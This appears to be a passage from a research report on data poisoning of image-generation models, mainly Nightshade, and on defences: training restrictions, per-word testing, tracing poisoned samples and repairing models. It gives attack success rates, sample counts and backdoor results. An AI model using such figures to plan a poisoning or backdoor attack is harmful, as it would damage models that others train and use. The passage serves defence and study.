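Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied personalisation on a few images, a much smaller kind of training than that of a base model. Textual inversion teaches a finished model a new object, such as a particular toy elephant, by learning a vector for a new word that stands for the object, while leaving the model's weights unchanged.

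Styborski and colleagues looked for where the poison acts by replacing the new word's vector with random ones and mapping which parts of the model's noise prediction changed. A word learned from clean pictures affected mostly the object, while the effect of one learned from poisoned pictures spread over the background. The perturbation covers the whole image, because the attacker's objective adds up errors from every location and the limit on visible change applies to each pixel separately.

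The poison also acted mostly at low and middle noise levels, below about 600 on a scale of 1,000. At the highest levels, the model receives almost pure noise and can predict it easily, so there is little error to learn from. Near zero, the noise is too faint for the model to detect, so it predicts almost no noise whatever word it is given. Textual inversion therefore learns mainly between these extremes, and attacks that maximise the same prediction error also have most of their effect there.

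The defence, Safe-Zone Training, combines three changes. It compresses the pictures heavily with JPEG, trains only at noise levels of 500 and above, and counts errors only in and just around the object. Another model marks the object's outline in advance. The largest main test used CustomConcept101, a public collection of 101 objects and other subjects, with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores below measure how closely the generated pictures resemble the clean originals:

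| Defence | Average over six kinds of poison | Encoder attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| JPEG compression | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Noise levels of 600 and above | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Object outline | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| JPEG and noise levels of 600 and above | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| JPEG and object outline | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Ordinary textual inversion scored 0.46 on clean pictures, so by this measure the defence removed nearly all of the damage. Three published purifiers averaged only 0.19 to 0.26. The defence takes little extra computing because it doesn't redraw the pictures with a diffusion model. The generated pictures tend to show too much of the object and too little of the scene in the prompt, but including a narrow border around the outline reduces this.

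These methods would probably help less for someone who wants to copy an artist's style. Style fills the whole picture, so there is no object to outline, and heavy compression damages brushwork. The six attacks didn't include Glaze or Nightshade. The encoder attack is the most similar to them, because it also moves the encoder's output towards its output for another picture. Restricting the noise levels barely helped against that attack unless the trainer also compressed the pictures.

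The restriction would also work poorly for base models. Textual inversion can skip the low noise levels because it starts from a finished model, which can already draw fine detail. A model trained from scratch without those levels would never learn to add that detail. Nightshade may also have much of its effect at the high noise levels that the restriction keeps, where the model depends most on the caption.

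### Nightshade on a base model

None of these studies tested its training method against Nightshade on a base model. The closest result is still the 2025 work on robust encoders, but that defence changes how the encoder processes pixels rather than how a model learns from its data.

Limits on individual samples may not help the company in the running example. Even if every sample has the same maximum influence, the company's 300 Nightshade images of dogs can still outweigh the 100 or so clean ones by three to one.

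The limits are more likely to work in training from scratch, where there might be 15,000 clean images to 300 poisoned ones. But shortening long gradients would help only if Nightshade's gradients are longer than those of ordinary pictures. Shan and colleagues attribute the attack's strength largely to samples that push the model in the same direction, and shortening a gradient doesn't change its direction. A trainer could use a small model to compare the gradient lengths of clean and Nightshade images with similar captions before paying for a full training run.

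## Checking a trained model and repairing it

A trainer can test the finished model before releasing it. The usual quality tests average scores over pictures generated from a broad set of prompts, which can almost completely hide damage to a single concept.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, provide figures that show this. The team, which includes Nightshade's developers, fine-tuned five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with poison for a different concept making up 1% of the data. A picture counted as accurate if its CLIP alignment score exceeded 0.236, as about 90% of a clean model's pictures do. The poisoned models reached 83.2% accuracy on 500 other concepts but only 11.6% on the poisoned one. Adding the poisoned concept to the other 500 lowers the average by just 0.14 percentage points, far less than the variation of 1.8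 points between the five models. (A clean model scored 90% in the main tests, so one attack may do slight damage elsewhere, but the average gives no hint of which word fails.)

Measures of visual appeal don't help detect poisoning either. Pictures of the poisoned concept passed an appeal test 92.0% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the others, because the model draws the wrong thing well.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Image-Perfect Imperfections* that, across successive versions of Stable Diffusion, better image quality is easy to assess, but an update's effect on other problems, such as safety, is less obvious.

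### A test for each word

Alternatively, a tester can give the model a fixed prompt for each word, such as "a photo of a dog", before and after every data update. The tester should use the same random seeds both times, so that each pair of pictures starts from the same noise. A classifier then names what each picture shows, and the tester looks for words whose failure rate has risen.

The company in the running example could test nearly every word that Nightshade might have corrupted. An ordinary Nightshade caption contains the target word, and a strong attack takes about 50 samples, so the company could limit the test to words that appear in at least 50 new captions. In LAION-Aesthetic, more than 92% of the 22,833 words appear in under 0.04% of captions, or 40 out of 100,000. If the company's data is similar, at most about 1,800 words are more common than that, and an attack on a rarer word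 would raise its count enough to include it in the test. Testing 1,800 words with ten pictures each would take 18,000 pictures, fewer than the 20,000 that Shan and colleagues generated to calculate their average scores.

Ten pictures per word are enough to find a strong attack. Suppose a clean model fails on 8% of pictures, and the company investigates any word for which at least six of the ten fail. This check would flag about one clean word in 24,000 by chance, and it would detect an attack with 85% success 99% of the time. It would detect an attack with 50% success only 38% of the time, so words with a smaller rise in failures are worth testing with more pictures.

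People should check some of the pictures too, since CLIP may still classify a six-legged dog as a dog. In the Nightshade study, 185 people each rated how accurately a prompt described 20 pictures. They generally found more failures than CLIP. For the model trained from scratch with 500 dirty-label samples, the attack success rate was 82% by human ratings and 77% by CLIP. A company could have people check the pictures for every word the classifier flags and for a random sample of the other words.

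Simple prompts work well for this test. With 200 samples on SDXL, Nightshade succeeded 91% of the time on simple prompts and 89% to 91% of the time when the prompt also asked for an unusual place, viewpoint, style or colour.

A classifier that checks only the main subject can miss an attack that narrows a concept, because a picture of a bald CEO still shows a CEO. *The Alignment Illusion* includes Nightshade attacks meant to make a model draw CEOs as bald, or old people as wearing glasses. On SDXL, the success measure, apparently the share of pictures with the target feature, rose from 5% to 75% for bald CEOs and from 27% to 89% for glasses. Because the clean model already scored 27% for glasses, a tester needs results from before the update for comparison. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, six Nightshade attacks of this kind scored between 52% and 94%.

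*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) argues that any fixed set of prompts limits which failures a test can find, and proposes a program that actively searches for them. A fixed set can miss a backdoor, for example, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted 500 backdoors in one model by fine-tuning it directly. The backdoors worked about 95% of the time, and the model still produced good images from ordinary prompts.

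### Damage to related concepts

An attack on "dog" also affects "puppy" and "husky". Shan and colleagues measured this effect on SDXL using the distance between the text encoder's vectors for the poisoned word and other words.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Average number of concepts | Attack success, 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
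| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The rates for distant words are within a clean model's normal error, but those for nearby words are high enough that a user can't avoid the damage by asking for a "big puppy". This spread can help a test, because a list that leaves out "dog" may still include some of the 18 or so other concepts within a distance of 6.

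The likely cause is that the text encoder gives "dog" and "puppy" similar vectors, so changing how the denoiser responds to one also changes how it responds to the other. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) reports a similar effect from deliberate retraining. After training moved two sexual terms closer to "nudity", four related terms had also moved closer, although the training didn't include them.

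Damage also spreads between words that are far apart in the text encoder but linked in meaning. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures for "a painting by Michael Whelan", a fantasy artist, but had little effect on Van Gogh's style. Shan and colleagues then attacked 28 art styles and tested the names of 195 artists known for them. With 100 samples per style, the attack succeeded on 77% to 81% of artist-name prompts, depending on the model, and with 200 it succeeded on 91% to 96%. A trainer should therefore test artists' names as well as styles. A few people who poison a shared style may also disrupt imitations of artists who never used Nightshade.

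### When the whole model fails

Poisoning enough concepts worsens the images a model generates even for prompts that nobody targeted. Shan and colleagues used 100 Nightshade samples per concept and measured overall quality by the average alignment score and by FID, a distance between the features of generated and real images (lower is better). The shares below assume that they added the poison to 100,000 clean pairs for SDXL and 1 million for the model trained from scratch.

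| Model | Concepts poisoned | Poison in training data | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL | 100 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL | 250 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| From scratch | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| From scratch | 100 | 1% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| From scratch | 500 | 5% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| From scratch | 1,000 | 9% | 0.22 | 44.2 |
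| Random noise, for comparison | | | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, both of SDXL's scores had moved about 70% of the way to those of random noise. The 25,000 poisoned samples made up a fifth of the data in the update, or a third if the appendix's lower count of clean pairs is right. Nightshade was designed to avoid needing such large shares.

The update didn't include the more than 600 million images on which SDXL first trained, so the 25,000 samples were more than a tiny fraction of the update's data. The experiments support the claim that a small fraction of poisoned images can ruin a chosen concept, but not that it can disable a whole model. When a model was trained from scratch, a smaller share of poison, about 5%, caused similar damage. If the same share applied to MONET, attackers would need roughly 5 million images, which would take about 135,000 hours to make on the graphics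 card used in the Nightshade study.

#### Why unrelated prompts fail

Ding and colleagues' explanation treats training as matching two maps, one of captions and one of images, on which similar items lie close together. In their account, a model can learn one false match, such as "bird" with a chandelier, as an exception. But hundreds of false matches conflict with one another and with the clean data, so the model learns an average of incompatible features that doesn't resemble anything in particular.

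Their cross-attention maps fit this account. When they poisoned only "bird", the region highlighted for the word took the shape of a chandelier, much as "hat" had turned into a banana in the Nightshade study. When they poisoned hundreds of concepts, the maps became scattered noise even for "seashell", which they hadn't targeted. A trainer could use these maps to tell an attack on one concept from damage to the whole model.

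They also defined a measure of how hard a dataset is to learn, called alignment difficulty. For an image $x_i$ with caption $y_i$ in a dataset of $N$ pairs, it is

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D(x_i,y_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D(x_i,x_k)-D(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

Here $D$ is a distance, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The first part is large when images don't fit their captions. The second is large when similar images have dissimilar captions, or dissimilar images have similar ones. Ding and colleagues proved, under simplified conditions, that poisoning more concepts can raise this difficulty. They conjecture that the model breaks down beyond some level of difficulty, but they can't calculate that level.

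Experiments with 40 samples per concept support the general idea. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, including Nightshade images for 100, 250 or 500 concepts, which made up 8%, 20% or 40% of the data. Accuracy on unpoisoned concepts fell from 90% to 72%, 63% and 55%. But when the team poisoned eight classes in a model with only ten simple ones, accuracy on the other two was still 87%, perhaps because so few classes leave little room for conflict.

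However, alignment difficulty is a poor way to check a suspicious dataset for poison. Dirty-label poison for 100 concepts gave a difficulty of 0.470 and an accuracy of 65%. Nightshade poison for 500 concepts gave a slightly lower difficulty, 0.465, but a worse accuracy, 57%. This is probably because the team calculated the distances with CLIP, which still matches most Nightshade images to their captions.

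CLIP can also miss damage in a model's output. When Ding and colleagues poisoned 100 concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with dirty-label samples, 85% of the model's pictures still passed the alignment test, but only 29% passed the appeal test. Many of the pictures were a single block of colour.

### Going back and finding the cause

If the model fails a test, the simplest repair is to return to the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from before the update. This removes all the poison the update added and takes no training, but the company loses everything else the update taught the model. The company also can't recall copies of the poisoned model that people have already downloaded.

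To regain the benefits of the update, the company has to find the poisoned images and run the update again without them. In the running example, the test by word would show that "dog" and its neighbours now produce cats, which narrows the search from 100,000 images to the roughly 400 with "dog" in the caption. The company could delete all of these, or run a detector such as LightShed on them to separate the 300 Nightshade images from the clean ones. It would then know which websites the poisoned images came from, and could also remove untreated work by the same artists, who probably don't want that in the training data either.

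When the failing word doesn't narrow the search, tracing the failure back to its source may help. Poison Forensics, a 2022 method by several of Nightshade's developers, finds the training samples responsible for a known failure. Li and colleagues say it traces an attack through its effects on the model's parameters. Its developers designed it for classifiers, and nobody seems to have tested it on an image generator poisoned with Nightshade. Estimating the effects of 100 million images would also take a lot of computing. However the company picks the suspect images, it can confirm its choice by repeating the update without them and checking whether the model draws dogs correctly again.

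Recovering a clean model is much more expensive after training from scratch. If the poison was present from the start, no clean checkpoint exists, and the company has to restart training. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours and cost about $600,000.

### Training further on clean data

Further training on clean data keeps the update, but it repairs the damage slowly. As described earlier, an attack with 500 samples still succeeded 84% of the time after 200,000 more clean pairs. Ding and colleagues tried the same repair on their model with 500 poisoned concepts:

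| Clean pairs added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 5,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 20,000 | 72% |
| 30,000 | 73% |
| Clean model, for comparison | 90% |

The original update had also used 30,000 clean pairs, yet these 30,000 restored only half of the lost accuracy, and most of that gain came from the first 10,000. Ding and colleagues conclude that going back to a clean version of the model is probably more efficient.

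Both experiments used random clean images, few of which show any one concept. If only one concept is corrupted, such as dogs, the company could instead train on clean dog pictures with captions focused on dogs. It could even generate those pictures with the checkpoint from before the update, since Nightshade gets much of its strength from consistent, generated guides. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would make sense mainly when repeating the update costs too much.

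### Editing a concept

Researchers have also developed ways to remove or change a concept in a finished model, by fine-tuning it or editing its weights directly. To repair a poisoned model, the edit would have to link "dog" to real dogs again, because removing the concept would still leave users without dogs. It would also have to repair "puppy", "husky" and any other words the poison had reached. The spread reported in the concept-graph study suggests that some of these words would improve along with "dog". The same spread could damage related words that had worked before, so the company would need to repeat its word-by-word test after the edit.

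No one seems to have published a test of this kind of edit on a model poisoned with Nightshade. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training samples. Shan and colleagues considered it impractical for models of this size and expected most trainers to return to an older version of the model.

### Repairing CLIP

CleanCLIP (Bansal and colleagues, 2023) repairs a CLIP model that has learned a backdoor. It fine-tunes the model on image-caption pairs that the trainer trusts, training the image and text encoders separately as well as together to weaken the false link between the trigger and its caption. This needs much less data than retraining CLIP, but the trainer must have a clean set. Li and colleagues list several later methods, including CleanerCLIP. InverTune, from 2026, reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes selectively.

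None of these methods would make a generator poisoned with Nightshade draw dogs again, because the poisoned training damages the denoiser and leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged. The methods are more useful for the CLIP models that trainers use to filter data or check outputs. If a company repaired a text encoder that its generator already used, it would have to test the generator again, because the denoiser learned from the old encoder's vectors.
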